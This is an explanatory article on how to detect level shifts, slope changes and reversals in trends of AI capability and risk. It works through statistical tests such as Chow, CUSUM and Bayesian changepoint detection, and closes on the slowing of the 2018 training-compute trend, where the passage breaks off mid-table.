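# When trends in AI capability and AI risk change speed or direction

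## What it means for a trend to bend, jump or reverse

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by repeatedly measuring the same things, such as the computing power used in training, each new model's score on a fixed test, and the share of harmful requests that a model carries out. These measurements often lie close to a line when plotted against time, and many forecasts about AI extend that line. People can use the forecasts to estimate how soon a dangerous ability might arrive and how much time remains to prepare safeguards. But a trend that has held for years can steepen, flatten, jump or reverse. The forecast then fails, and how badly depends on which of these changes occurred.

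### Basic terms

An *indicator* is a number that someone measures repeatedly to track AI capability or AI risk, such as a score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) or a rate of harmful behaviour. These measurements form a series, and its *trend* is how much the indicator typically rises or falls from one measurement to the next. A *break*, also called a regime change, is a lasting change in the process that produces the series, and it appears as a change in the series' level, slope or both. Each invented series below has six measurements at equal intervals.

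| Pattern | Invented series | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| *Level shift*: a one-off jump or drop, after which the old slope continues | 10, 12, 14, 24, 26, 28 | 2, 2, 10, 2, 2 |
| *Slope change*: a lasting change in how fast the indicator rises or falls | 10, 12, 14, 19, 24, 29 | 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 |
| *Reversal*: a change of direction, from rising to falling or from falling to rising | 10, 12, 14, 12, 10, 8 | 2, 2, −2, −2, −2 |
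| *Non-monotonic* series: one with at least one reversal that is more than noise | 10, 14, 18, 13, 8, 15 | 4, 4, −5, −5, 7 |

The level shift and the slope change end at almost the same value, 28 and 29, but six measurements later, if nothing else happens, the first series is at 40 and the second at 59. Early on, it can be impossible to tell which kind of break has occurred. Someone who has seen only 10, 12, 14, 24 cannot know whether the next value will be 26 or 34. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes a disagreement of this sort about Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. He writes that the results of the public models alone could be explained by a single step up with Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. He no longer finds that explanation tenable once he includes Anthropic's unreleased internal models.

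### Two indicators and the logarithmic scale

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Measuring tasks by human working time puts very easy and very hard tests on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR needed such a scale because no existing benchmark had some questions easy enough for GPT-2 and others hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

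The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, statistically combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model. A model scores higher for doing well on harder benchmarks, and the method infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several of them. The scores have no meaning in isolation, because Epoch AI set the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

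The time horizon has grown roughly exponentially, which means that it is multiplied by the same factor in each period. Charts of such growth usually have a logarithmic (log) scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications rather than equal additions. The step from 1 to 2 is therefore as long as the step from 8 to 16, and the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 forms a straight line. An indicator that starts at *a* and has a *doubling time* of *d* months follows *y* = *a* · 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log *y* = log *a* + *t*/*d*, a straight line with slope 1/*d*. Halving the doubling time therefore doubles the slope, but it squares the factor by which the indicator grows in a year. That factor is about 3.3 for a doubling time of 7 months and almost 11 for one of 3.5 months.

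### Acceleration depends on the scale

Whether a trend accelerates depends on the scale used to measure it. The series 1, 2, 4, 8 accelerates on an ordinary scale, where its steps are 1, 2 and 4, but on a base-2 log scale it becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, which rises at a constant rate. Any series that only rises becomes a straight line on some scale. A reversal remains on any increasing scale, because such a scale preserves the order of the measurements. The series 1, 3, 2 rises and then falls whether we take logarithms (0, 1.58, 1) or squares (1, 9, 4). A scale that runs the other way, such as error rate instead of success rate, turns the peak into a trough, but the trend still reverses.

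The same progress can look steady in ECI points but accelerating in minutes of time horizon. When the ECI came out, Epoch AI observed that a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. A series of models scoring 130, 135, 140 and 145 points might then have time horizons of 30, 60, 120 and 240 minutes.

One of these pictures could be called the true one only if general capability had a natural unit, and two essays from 2026 argue that it has none. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob notes that a benchmark's designer chooses the tasks and their weights, and that these choices stretch some regions of ability and compress others. Ten points gained early may therefore represent quite different progress from ten points gained late. Vaintrob is more comfortable with the time horizon, because minutes of human work are a real quantity outside the test.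 Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, doubts that this helps, because capability need not be proportional to minutes, even though minutes are a proper unit of time. If an indicator doubles every six months, it gains more in the latest seven months than in all the time before. Task lengths that double at this rate must grow this way, but it is hard to believe that capability does.

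Some of the arbitrariness is harmless. The statistical model behind the ECI predicts a score from α(*C* − *D*), where *C* is the AI model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The predictions stay the same if a constant is added to every *C* and *D*, or if every *C* and *D* is divided by some number and every α is multiplied by it. The zero point and the size of one ECI point are therefore free choices, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. A different choice would multiply the slopes before and after a break by the same factor, so their ratio would not change. This supports Epoch AI's position that the absolute slope of the ECI means nothing but a relative change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports such a change, an acceleration of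 90% in April 2024.

The ratio does change, however, if the scale is stretched unevenly, and the evidence for the ECI's particular spacing is weak. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But Lewis points out that the research paper behind the index put the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at possibly twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people had found the later advance less impressive. The paper's explanations were that many notable models had come out between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and that data on the older models were sparse. Lewis attributes the spacing to the modelling assumptions. The paper also tested a differently shaped curve for the relation between capability and score. That curve fitted the data about equally well (an R² of 0.868 against 0.864), so the data gave little reason to prefer one spacing to the other.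 Lewis accepts that the choice between these curves makes little difference to the broad trend.

A forecaster can accept all this and keep forecasting, because a forecast on a given scale only requires that the scale stay fixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes this approach. It fits several curves to the data up to a certain date, measures how far each curve misses the later values, chiefly over the next six months, then moves the date forward and repeats. A curve that does well in this test is useful whatever its unit means. A commenter under Vaintrob's essay makes the same point and asks for a counterexample in which straight lines stop predicting well merely because someone had warped the scale to make them straight.

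The reply works, within limits. Epoch AI recalculates the whole ECI as new results arrive, which can slightly shift the scores of old models, so a fair test has to compare forecast and outcome on the same edition of the scale. Lewis also objects that forecasters seldom limit themselves to predicting scores. They eventually name a score at which AI would transform the economy, and choosing that threshold brings back the question of what the score measures. An acceleration of 90% on an index is therefore good evidence that the old trend line would now predict scores that are too low, but much weaker evidence that capability itself is growing 90% faster. A claim that a trend has reversed requires only the order of the measurements, not a unit.

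When an indicator combines several tests, even the ranking of systems can depend on how the tests are weighted. Vaintrob gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems in tiers. One system solves about 40% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 20% of those in Tier 4, the hardest, while another solves 60% and 5%. If both groups count equally, the second system leads by 32.5% to 30%. If Tier 4 counts double, the first leads by 26.7% to 23.3%. Changing the weights could therefore create or remove a reversal without any change in the models.

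### Why a series of records cannot fall

Many charts of AI progress leave out most models. A *frontier series* includes a model only if, on release, it scored strictly higher than every earlier model. Epoch AI calls this "SOTA on release" (SOTA means state of the art). Suppose six models, in order of release, score 10, 14, 12, 15, 13 and 11. The frontier series is 10, 14, 15, so the chart doesn't show that each of the last two models scored lower than the one before it.

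A frontier series includes only records, so it can never fall and cannot show a reversal. At most, it shows a stretch without new points, which looks the same whether new models fall just short of the record, fall far short of it or do not come out at all. This hides real declines between releases. In the results of METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), OpenAI's o3 has a time horizon of 121 minutes. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released a month later, has a time horizon of 101 minutes, so a frontier series leaves it out.

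Charting only record-setting models is often reasonable for capability, since the usual question is what the best available system can do, and an old record-holder does not become less able when a weaker model appears. It suits risk less well. People may be using the newer model, and if it behaves harmfully more often than its predecessor, a chart of record-low rates won't show the increase. Epoch AI also ran its analysis on the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a series that can go down as well as up.

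### Time, size and generation

The statement "the indicator rose and then fell" is incomplete unless the horizontal axis is named. Three axes are common in work on AI.

A trend plotted against *calendar time* uses measurements from whatever models were current at each date, often from different companies. A trend plotted against *model size* uses measurements from a family of models that one developer trained in much the same way but with different numbers of parameters (the values a model learns in training), and these models may all date from the same week. A trend plotted against *generation* uses measurements from successive versions of one product line, such as the second, third and fourth releases of the same assistant.

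A trend can reverse along one axis, such as model size, without reversing along another, such as time. For example, a small, a medium and a large model from one family might give harmful answers to 20%, 35% and 15% of test prompts. The rate of harmful answers rises and then falls with size, but these results don't show how it changes over time. A forecast based on them has to assume that future models will be larger and otherwise alike, but developers usually change the training data and methods too.

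Calendar time can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose company A's assistant gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts in its first version and 8% in its second, while company B's goes from 40% to 35%. If the companies take turns releasing one model a year, starting with A, and a researcher tests only the newest model each year, the results are 10%, 40%, 8% and 35%. This trend reverses twice even though both product lines improved. The results are correct for the newest model each year, but they are a poor guide to how either company's next version will behave.

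### Noise, and the need for three measurements

No measurement of an AI model is exact. *Noise* is the part of a measured value that comes from chance errors in measurement. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Indices*, a guide for social scientists, gives the standard formula *W* = *X* + ε, where *W* is the observed value, *X* is the true value, and ε is an error that averages zero over many measurements.

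One cause of noise is a shortage of suitable questions. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a test that spreads its questions over a wide range of difficulty has only a few at any one level, and the score of a model near that level depends on those few. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person eight hours or more, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the upper end of the confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) was 2.3 times the estimate. METR had measured human working times for only 5 of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest. An error in an estimated time affects every model that attempts the task, so it may not average out as random noise would.

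The ECI is noisy too. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 134.3, with an interval from 129.9 to 138.7. The next record, set by Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024, is 135.2, well inside that interval. It is uncertain which model was better, and slightly different test results could have turned this small rise into a small fall.

It takes at least three measurements to see a reversal, because two give only one direction. Separating a level shift from a slope change takes at least four, because the step after the break has to show whether the old pace has returned. These minimums hold only for measurements without noise. Suppose an indicator is not changing and three measurements of it differ purely by chance. The lowest, middle and highest values can arrive in six equally likely orders, and in four of them the second measurement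 is the highest or the lowest of the three. A flat indicator will thus appear to reverse two times out of three. A dip therefore deserves attention only when it is large compared with the noise, and statistical tests for a break try to establish whether it is.

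## How statisticians detect a change in a trend

A test for a break compares two descriptions of the same measurements, one with a single trend throughout and one with a trend that changes at some date. The second always fits at least as well because it has more numbers to adjust, so the statistician has to judge whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. That is fairly easy when the date of the suspected break comes from outside the data, and much harder when it comes from looking at the chart.

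### A known date: the Chow test

The economist Gregory Chow proposed the standard test for a known date in 1960. It works with *residuals*, the vertical distances between the measurements and a fitted line. Squaring the residuals and adding them up gives the residual sum of squares (RSS), which is small when the line fits well. The test fits one line to all the points, then a separate line to the points on each side of the date, and computes

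*F* = ((RSS of one line − RSS of two lines) / *k*) / (RSS of two lines / (*n* − 2*k*))

Here *n* is the number of points and *k* is the number of parameters per line, which is 2 for a straight line (its level and slope). The top of the fraction is the improvement in fit for each extra parameter, and the bottom estimates the noise that remains. In a long series without a break, *F* averages about 1.

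Suppose an indicator has the values 0.1, 0.9, 2.1, 2.9, 5.1, 6.9, 9.1 and 10.9 at times *t* = 0 to 7. A single line through them has a slope of 1.59, a residual sum of squares (RSS) of 2.77 and an R² of 0.974, so it accounts for 97.4% of the variation in the values. Two lines split after *t* = 3 have slopes of 0.96 and 1.96 and a joint RSS of 0.064. The *F* statistic for a break is therefore ((2.77 − 0.064)/2) / (0.064/4), or about 85. If there were no break, *F* would exceed 6.94 (the 5% critical value) only 5% of the time and reach 85 about once in 2,000 times.

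The single line has an R² of 0.974 even though the slope doubles. Almost any series that keeps rising has a high R² because a rising line accounts for most of its variation. The residuals are more informative. In order, they are 0.9, 0.1, −0.3, −1.1, −0.4, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Noise would scatter the signs, but here the measurements lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, as they do when a trend bends upwards. The bend also affects forecasts, since at *t* = 12 the single line predicts 18.2 and the later of the two lines predicts 20.7.

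A large *F* does not show whether the level or the slope changed. To find out, a statistician can estimate the jump between the two lines at the break and the difference between their slopes. In the example, the jump at *t* = 3 is 0.16 with a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 0.19, so the true jump could easily be zero. The slopes differ by 1.00 with a standard error of 0.08, so the example has a change in slope without a clear shift in level.

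### Why searching for the date raises false alarms

The Chow test is valid only if the analyst chooses the break date without looking at the data. Usually, an analyst sees a bend in a chart and then tests for a break there. *Is U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth Slowing?*, by Ball, Schimmelpfennig and Wang, warns that a test with a date chosen from the data can indicate a break when there is none. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates are not independent because they share most of their data, so their combined rate is lower than 40% but still well above 5%.

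The solution is to make the search part of the test. In 1960, Richard Quandt suggested computing the test statistic at every possible date and keeping the largest value, known as the supremum. This value does not follow the usual *F* distribution because, as Andrews (1993) explains in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, a series without a break has no break date to estimate. Andrews derived the distribution of the supremum for long series. The search has to exclude dates close to either end, where one of the two fits would rest on very few points. When it excludes 15% of the dates at each end and one coefficient is free to change, the 5% critical value rises from 3.84 for a known date to about 8.7. Andrews's critical values assume explanatory variables that fluctuate around a stable level. Time only increases, so a test on a trend line needs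 different critical values.

The eight-point example is too short for this theory, but a cruder correction works. If each line needs at least three points, only three dates are possible. *F* is 72 for a split after *t* = 2, 85 after *t* = 3 and 6.7 after *t* = 4. Multiplying the smallest of the three probabilities, 0.0005, by the number of dates gives 0.0016, so the break is still statistically significant. The analysis of TasteVal, a measure of AI research skill, also scans possible dates with the Chow test.

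The splits after *t* = 2 and *t* = 3 fit almost equally well, so the existence of the break is much more certain than its date. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) explains why breaks are generally hard to date. Only the measurements around a break help to date it, so adding years of data far from the break hardly narrows the date down. Larger breaks are easier to date. When the break is small, the common method of computing confidence intervals for the date makes them too narrow. One alternative has more accurate coverage, but its intervals can be wide enough to include the whole sample.

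O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's theoretical critical values also perform poorly when the explanatory variables are highly persistent (staying high or low for long stretches) or when the amount of noise varies. They recommend a wild bootstrap, which derives the critical value from the data. In its simplest form, a researcher fits a single line, multiplies each residual by +1 or −1 at random, and adds the results back to the line. This produces an artificial series that has no break but is as noisy at each date as the real one. The researcher repeats this thousands of times and searches each artificial series for its best break. If fewer than 5% of the artificial series have a supremum as large as the real one, the break is significant.

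In some series, chance deviations accumulate. In a *random walk* with drift, each value equals the previous value plus an average step plus a random error. Each error carries into all later values, so the series can stay below its old trend line for years without any change in the underlying process. Econometricians say such a series has a unit root. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, lists tests that distinguish unit roots from broken trends as one of the field's three major innovations of the preceding fifteen years. An ordinary Chow test cannot make this distinction because it assumes that errors in successive measurements are unrelated.

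### Milestones and placebo dates

Analysts who choose the date of a possible change from outside information don't have to search the data for it, but they may credit a famous event with a change that only happened around the same time. They can guard against this by repeating the test at placebo dates, when nothing notable happened. If the test finds equally strong changes at those dates, it doesn't support crediting the event.

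*Coupled-NeuralHP* (Rafe and Das, 2026) did this for AI in 2022, using monthly counts of AI patent publications in the United States and an index of Google searches for 20 AI-related terms. For each month of 2022, Rafe and Das took the 12 months before and the 12 months after. They fitted their forecasting model once to the whole window and once to each half, as in a Chow test, and scored the month by how much the separate fits improved on the single one. Four months contained a milestone, and the other eight served as placebos. The milestones were the image generators DALL-E 2 in April and Stable Diffusion in August, the White House's AI Bill of Rights in October, and ChatGPT in November.

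A placebo month, February, ranked first with a score of 0.358. The month of DALL-E 2 was second with 0.130, and the month of ChatGPT was eleventh of twelve with −3.711. The separate fits did better than the single one only in the top two months. The average score was −2.09 for the milestones and −2.26 for the placebos. According to the appendix, no milestone reached the top three, but its own results put DALL-E 2 second. That second place means little, because at least one of the four milestones would land in the top two 58% of the time even if the scores had nothing to do with the milestones.

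The same arithmetic weakens the negative result. Eight of the twelve months were placebos, so a placebo would rank first two times in three by chance. Neighbouring windows also share 23 of their 24 months, so a real break in April could raise the scores of February and March. The United States usually publishes patent applications about 18 months after filing, so most inventions that ChatGPT inspired would not have appeared in the year after its release. Rafe and Das thus have no evidence that any milestone changed these two series at the time, and their data provide very little evidence about AI capability.

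### Several breaks, and how many to allow

A long series may break more than once. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's method chooses all the break dates together. For *m* breaks, it fits *m* + 1 lines and picks the dates *T*₁, …, *T*ₘ that minimize the total RSS. Trying every combination soon takes a lot of computation, since there are 156,849 ways to place three breaks in a series of 100 points. However, Casini and Perron point out that a series of *T* points contains at most *T*(*T* + 1)/2 different segments, which is 5,050 for 100 points. A computer can fit a line to each segment once, store its RSS, and then find the *m* + 1 consecutive segments that cover the series with the smallest total RSS.

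A simpler procedure finds the single break that best fits the data, keeps it in place, and then looks for the next one. This works for many kinds of data, but Casini and Perron report that it fails for breaks in a linear trend, the case that matters most for forecasts about AI. When the slope changes twice, the best single break may not be near either of the true breaks.

Each added break lowers the RSS or leaves it unchanged, so the RSS alone cannot determine how many breaks to allow. In *segmented regression*, which fits a series of straight lines, a common solution is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

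BIC = *n* · ln(RSS/*n*) + *p* · ln *n*

The first part is lower when the model fits the data more closely, and the second adds a penalty for each of the *p* fitted parameters. Statisticians choose the model with the lowest BIC. In the eight-point example, one line has two parameters and a BIC of −4.3. Two lines have five parameters, counting the date of the break, and a BIC of −28.2, so the model with the break is chosen. A second line lowers the BIC only if it reduces the RSS by more than 54% with eight points, or more than 13% with 100. Statisticians disagree about how large the penalty for the date should be, and stricter versions of the criterion detect fewer breaks. The BIC also doesn't show how often this method would choose a break by mistake.

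Some segmented regressions require the lines to meet: *y* = *a* + *bt* + *d* · max(0, *t* − τ). The slope is *b* before the date τ and *b* + *d* after it. This version has one fewer parameter, which helps when the series is short. But it can't represent a level shift, so it fits a sudden jump as a steep stretch of line.

### CUSUM

Other methods add up deviations instead of comparing fits. The *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) at time *t* is the sum of all deviations up to *t* from the average of the whole series. In a stable series, positive and negative deviations keep cancelling out, so the sum stays near zero. If the average changes, deviations of one sign accumulate before the change and deviations of the other sign cancel them afterwards, so the sum is furthest from zero at the change.

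To look for a slope change, we can apply this method to the steps between measurements. The steps in the eight-point example are 0.8, 1.2, 0.8, 2.2, 1.8, 2.2 and 1.8, with an average of 1.54. The running sums of their deviations from that average are −0.74, −1.09, −1.83, −1.17, −0.91, −0.26 and 0. The largest excursion comes after the third step, at *t* = 3, which is where the slope changes. A *permutation test* shuffles the steps and counts how often a random order produces an excursion at least as large. This happens only if the three small steps all come first or all come last, which is 2 of the 35 ways to place them. The p-value, the probability of an excursion at least this large by chance, is 0.057. The test just misses significance at the 5% level on data for which the Chow test gives *F* = 85, because it assumes less about the data and seven steps have too few arrangements to compensate.

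The permutation test also requires that the values could have come in any order. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the test to a series that does not meet this condition. The paper measures how far a single general factor explains the scores of 22 language models on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. If models that do well on one benchmark do well on all of them, the factor's share of the variation is close to 100%. Krakauer added the models in order of release and recalculated the share after each addition. The share peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. Its CUSUM was furthest from zero in early 2024, with a p-value of 0.004 from 10,000 random reorderings. The ratio between the strongest factor and the next one gave a p-value below 0.001 at the same point.

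Krakauer warns that successive values in such a series use the same data points except for one. For example, the share after 15 models includes all 14 models counted in the share before it. Each value therefore stays close to the last, and the series drifts slowly even if nothing changes.

This can mislead even with a fair coin. Suppose eight tosses come up heads, heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, heads. The running proportion of heads is 1, 1, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.43 and 0.5. Its CUSUM peaks after the third toss, and random reorderings of these eight numbers match that peak only 2 times in 56. This gives a p-value of 0.036, a statistically significant result even though the probability of heads was the same on every toss.

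Krakauer adds that the permutation test cannot distinguish a gradual trend from a break. The very small p-values are thus weak evidence for an abrupt change in 2024. The paper has better evidence that the factor weakened, because it also analyses non-overlapping groups of models from successive periods. The factor's share fell from 92% to 80% and then to 64% across these groups, although the last group has only four models. Even if this fall were well established, it would show only that different skills rise together less closely, and capability could still be growing at the same rate.

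### Detecting a break while it happens

The methods described so far analyze a finished series. Someone who monitors AI progress wants to notice an acceleration soon after it begins, but detecting changes sooner means accepting more false alarms.

A version of CUSUM for this purpose keeps a running total, *S*, that starts at zero. With each new step *x*, *S* becomes max(0, *S* + *x* − *m* − *a*), where *m* is the expected step and *a* is an allowance for noise. The method raises an alarm when *S* passes a threshold. With an expected step of 1 and an allowance of 0.5, the values of *S* in the example are 0, 0, 0, 0.7, 1.0, 1.7 and 2.0. A threshold of 1.5 triggers the alarm at *t* = 6, three measurements after the slope changed. A threshold of 0.5 triggers it at *t* = 4, but any single step larger than 2 would also trigger it, even if the step were pure noise.

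*Bayesian online changepoint detection*, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay introduced, produces a probability instead of an alarm. After each measurement it updates the probability of every possible *run length*, the number of measurements since the last break. It needs a hazard rate *H*, which is the assumed probability of a break at any one step. With only two possibilities, an old trend that continues and a new one that has just begun, the update is

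P(new trend) = *H* · *p*(new) / (*H* · *p*(new) + (1 − *H*) · *p*(old))

where *p*(new) and *p*(old) are how probable each trend makes the latest measurement. Suppose *H* is 0.1 and the measurement is 20 times as probable under a new trend. The probability of a break rises from 10% to 69%. If the next measurement also favours the new trend by 20 to 1, it reaches about 98%; if it favours the old one by as much, it falls back to 10%. The method can thus treat an isolated surprise as an outlier. But the result depends on the assumed hazard rate. With *H* at 0.01, the first surprising measurement would raise the probability to only 17%.

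Ho, Denain and colleagues tested how quickly benchmark data could reveal an acceleration (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025, the paper behind the ECI). They simulated models whose capability rises linearly at first, then 2, 4 or 8 times as fast. They used these capabilities to generate noisy benchmark scores, with each model taking only a quarter of the benchmarks. They then estimated capability from the scores alone and fitted a line with one break to the record-setting models, estimating the break date from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected once the slope after the break exceeded the slope before it by a set factor.

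At the baseline noise level, the method detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months if all models accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when a quarter did. The size of the acceleration mattered little, and the method detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one. These delays are rough guides because the paper's main text and appendix describe somewhat different simulation settings.

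This speed comes with a high rate of false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of observation. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would be only 2.6 times as likely with an acceleration as without one, so a forecaster who thought an acceleration 20% likely should raise that to about 40% after an alarm. The false alarms probably occur partly because the method compares two slopes without accounting for their uncertainty. A slope fitted to a few months of data can easily come out twice as steep by chance. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that other evidence can then confirm.

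On real data the method placed a break in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just below the paper's threshold of 2. When Ho and colleagues added the sparse data from before 2023, the factor fell to about 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024. Strictly, neither result counts as a detection, but the threshold is a convention, and an acceleration by a factor of 1.95 would matter just as much to a forecaster as one by a factor of 2.

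Epoch AI tests eight curves by refitting each one as the data grow and scoring its forecasts, a method called *expanding-window cross-validation*. For the eight-point example, the table below compares a line fitted to all earlier points with a line fitted to only the last three.

| Time | Actual value | Forecast from all earlier points | Forecast from the last three points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 4 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
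| *t* = 5 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| *t* = 6 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| *t* = 7 | 10.9 | 9.9 | 11.0 |
| Average miss | | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Both lines miss the first value after the break by more than 1, because the earlier data contain no sign of it. The three-point line recovers within two measurements, but the line through all the data is still too low at the end. Four misses in the same direction are a sign that the trend has changed. Without a break, the three-point line would usually have forecast worse, because it averages out less noise. Cross-validation shows which line would have forecast better so far, but a better forecast does not by itself show that a break occurred.

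### Testing for a reversal

To test whether a trend rises and then falls, researchers have often fitted a quadratic curve, *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*², and checked whether *c* is negative and statistically significant. But *c* can also be negative when a trend rises more and more slowly without falling, because a negative *c* only means that the curve bends downwards.

The natural logarithm of *x* is such a trend. A quadratic curve fitted to its values at *x* = 1, 2, …, 20 has a *c* almost eight standard errors below zero. The fitted curve peaks at about *x* = 17.9 and then declines, although the logarithm increases at every step. The peak comes entirely from the quadratic formula, which cannot level off without eventually reversing direction.

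Jo Thori Lind and Halvor Mehlum's U-test is stricter. It uses the slope of the quadratic, which is *b* + 2*cx* at any point. For a rise followed by a fall, this slope must be significantly positive at the lowest *x* in the data and significantly negative at the highest. The p-value of the whole test is the larger of the two, so both slopes must be significant. In the logarithm example, the slope at *x* = 20 is negative, but its p-value is about 0.06, so the test correctly finds no reversal. With twice as many measurements over the same range, that p-value falls below 0.02 and the test finds a reversal that does not exist. The U-test still assumes a quadratic shape, and more data can make a false result more significant without correcting that assumption.

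Uri Simonsohn's two-lines test drops that assumption. It fits one straight line to the low values of *x* and another to the high values, and finds a reversal only if the two slopes have opposite signs and each is significant. Any two lines fitted to the logarithm both slope upwards, so the test does not report a reversal there. To choose the dividing point, an algorithm fits a flexible curve and locates the flat region around its peak or trough. It then divides the data within that region so that the line with the weaker evidence gets more of the data. Both tests look for a single turn, so both may fail to detect the reversals in a series that turns twice.

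Many series in AI safety are too short for either test. With six model generations, the two-lines test estimates four parameters from six points, so each slope would have to be more than 4.3 times its standard error to be statistically significant. Researchers can compare models more directly if each measurement summarises many prompts. Suppose that a small, a medium and a large model give harmful answers to 20%, 35% and 15% of 200 prompts each. The rise is then 3.4 times its standard error and the fall 4.7 times, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain either. But those standard errors do not cover differences between training runs. The comparison shows that these three models differ, but researchers would need to test more models to show that size is the reason.

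## Training compute after 2018: a trend that slowed

Training compute is the number of operations a computer performs to train a model. It is an input to AI progress, but forecasters often use it as an indicator of capability because larger training runs have usually produced better models. In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and compute* reported that the compute of the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. A forecaster who extended that trend to 2023 would have overestimated GPT-4's training compute by a factor of about 4,000.

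### What OpenAI measured and predicted

OpenAI chose results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate that compute. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that the trend rested on only 15 systems. In the headline comparison, AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind published in October 2017, used over 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced only a sevenfold increase.

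OpenAI counted the operations in each network where possible. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (A *petaflop/s-day* is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.) OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of 2 or 3, and errors of that size cannot explain a miss by a factor of 4,000.

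The post contained no forecast for 2023, so the calculation below tests the trend line rather than a prediction by OpenAI. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to feel confident that the trend would stop in the short term, and that it could continue for several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough. But it also wrote that past trends were not enough to predict how long the growth would last, and that cost and physics would eventually limit it.

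### Extending the line to GPT-4

1. AlexNet's 0.0058 petaflop/s-days times 300,000 gives 1,740 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero, or 1.5 × 10²³ operations.
2. GPT-4 came out 65 months after AlphaGo Zero. At 3.4 months each, that is 19.1 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 570,000.
3. The line therefore predicts about 8.5 × 10²⁸ operations for GPT-4.
4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so the prediction is about 4,000 times too high.

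The result depends heavily on the starting point. Epoch AI's table puts AlphaGo Zero at only 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, about 230 times less than OpenAI's estimate. Starting from that figure, the same 19.1 doublings would overshoot GPT-4 by a factor of only 18. On Epoch's figures, however, the largest run of that time was GNMT, Google's translation system from September 2016, at 6.6 × 10²¹ operations. OpenAI's own estimate for GNMT is almost the same. Between AlexNet and GNMT, compute doubled every 3.5 months, so OpenAI's growth rate does not depend on AlphaGo Zero. Extending that rate from GNMT to GPT-4 gives about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which is still more than 2,000 times too high.

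The revised figures also change when growth appears to have slowed. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, argued that the trend had ended almost as soon as OpenAI published it, because compute had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings. That comparison started from the high estimate for AlphaGo Zero. In Epoch AI's table, the record for training compute doubled between five and six times over those three years. It rose by a factor of only 1.3 between GNMT and August 2019, then by a factor of 36 by the release of GPT-3 in May 2020. Someone tracking the record would have concluded in mid-2019 that growth had nearly stopped, and a year later that it was faster than ever.

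### A jump that looked like a steeper slope

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems, about eight times as many as OpenAI, and divided the history of training compute into three eras.

| Period | Models in the fit | Doubling time | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All (19) | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale (72) | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale (16) | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

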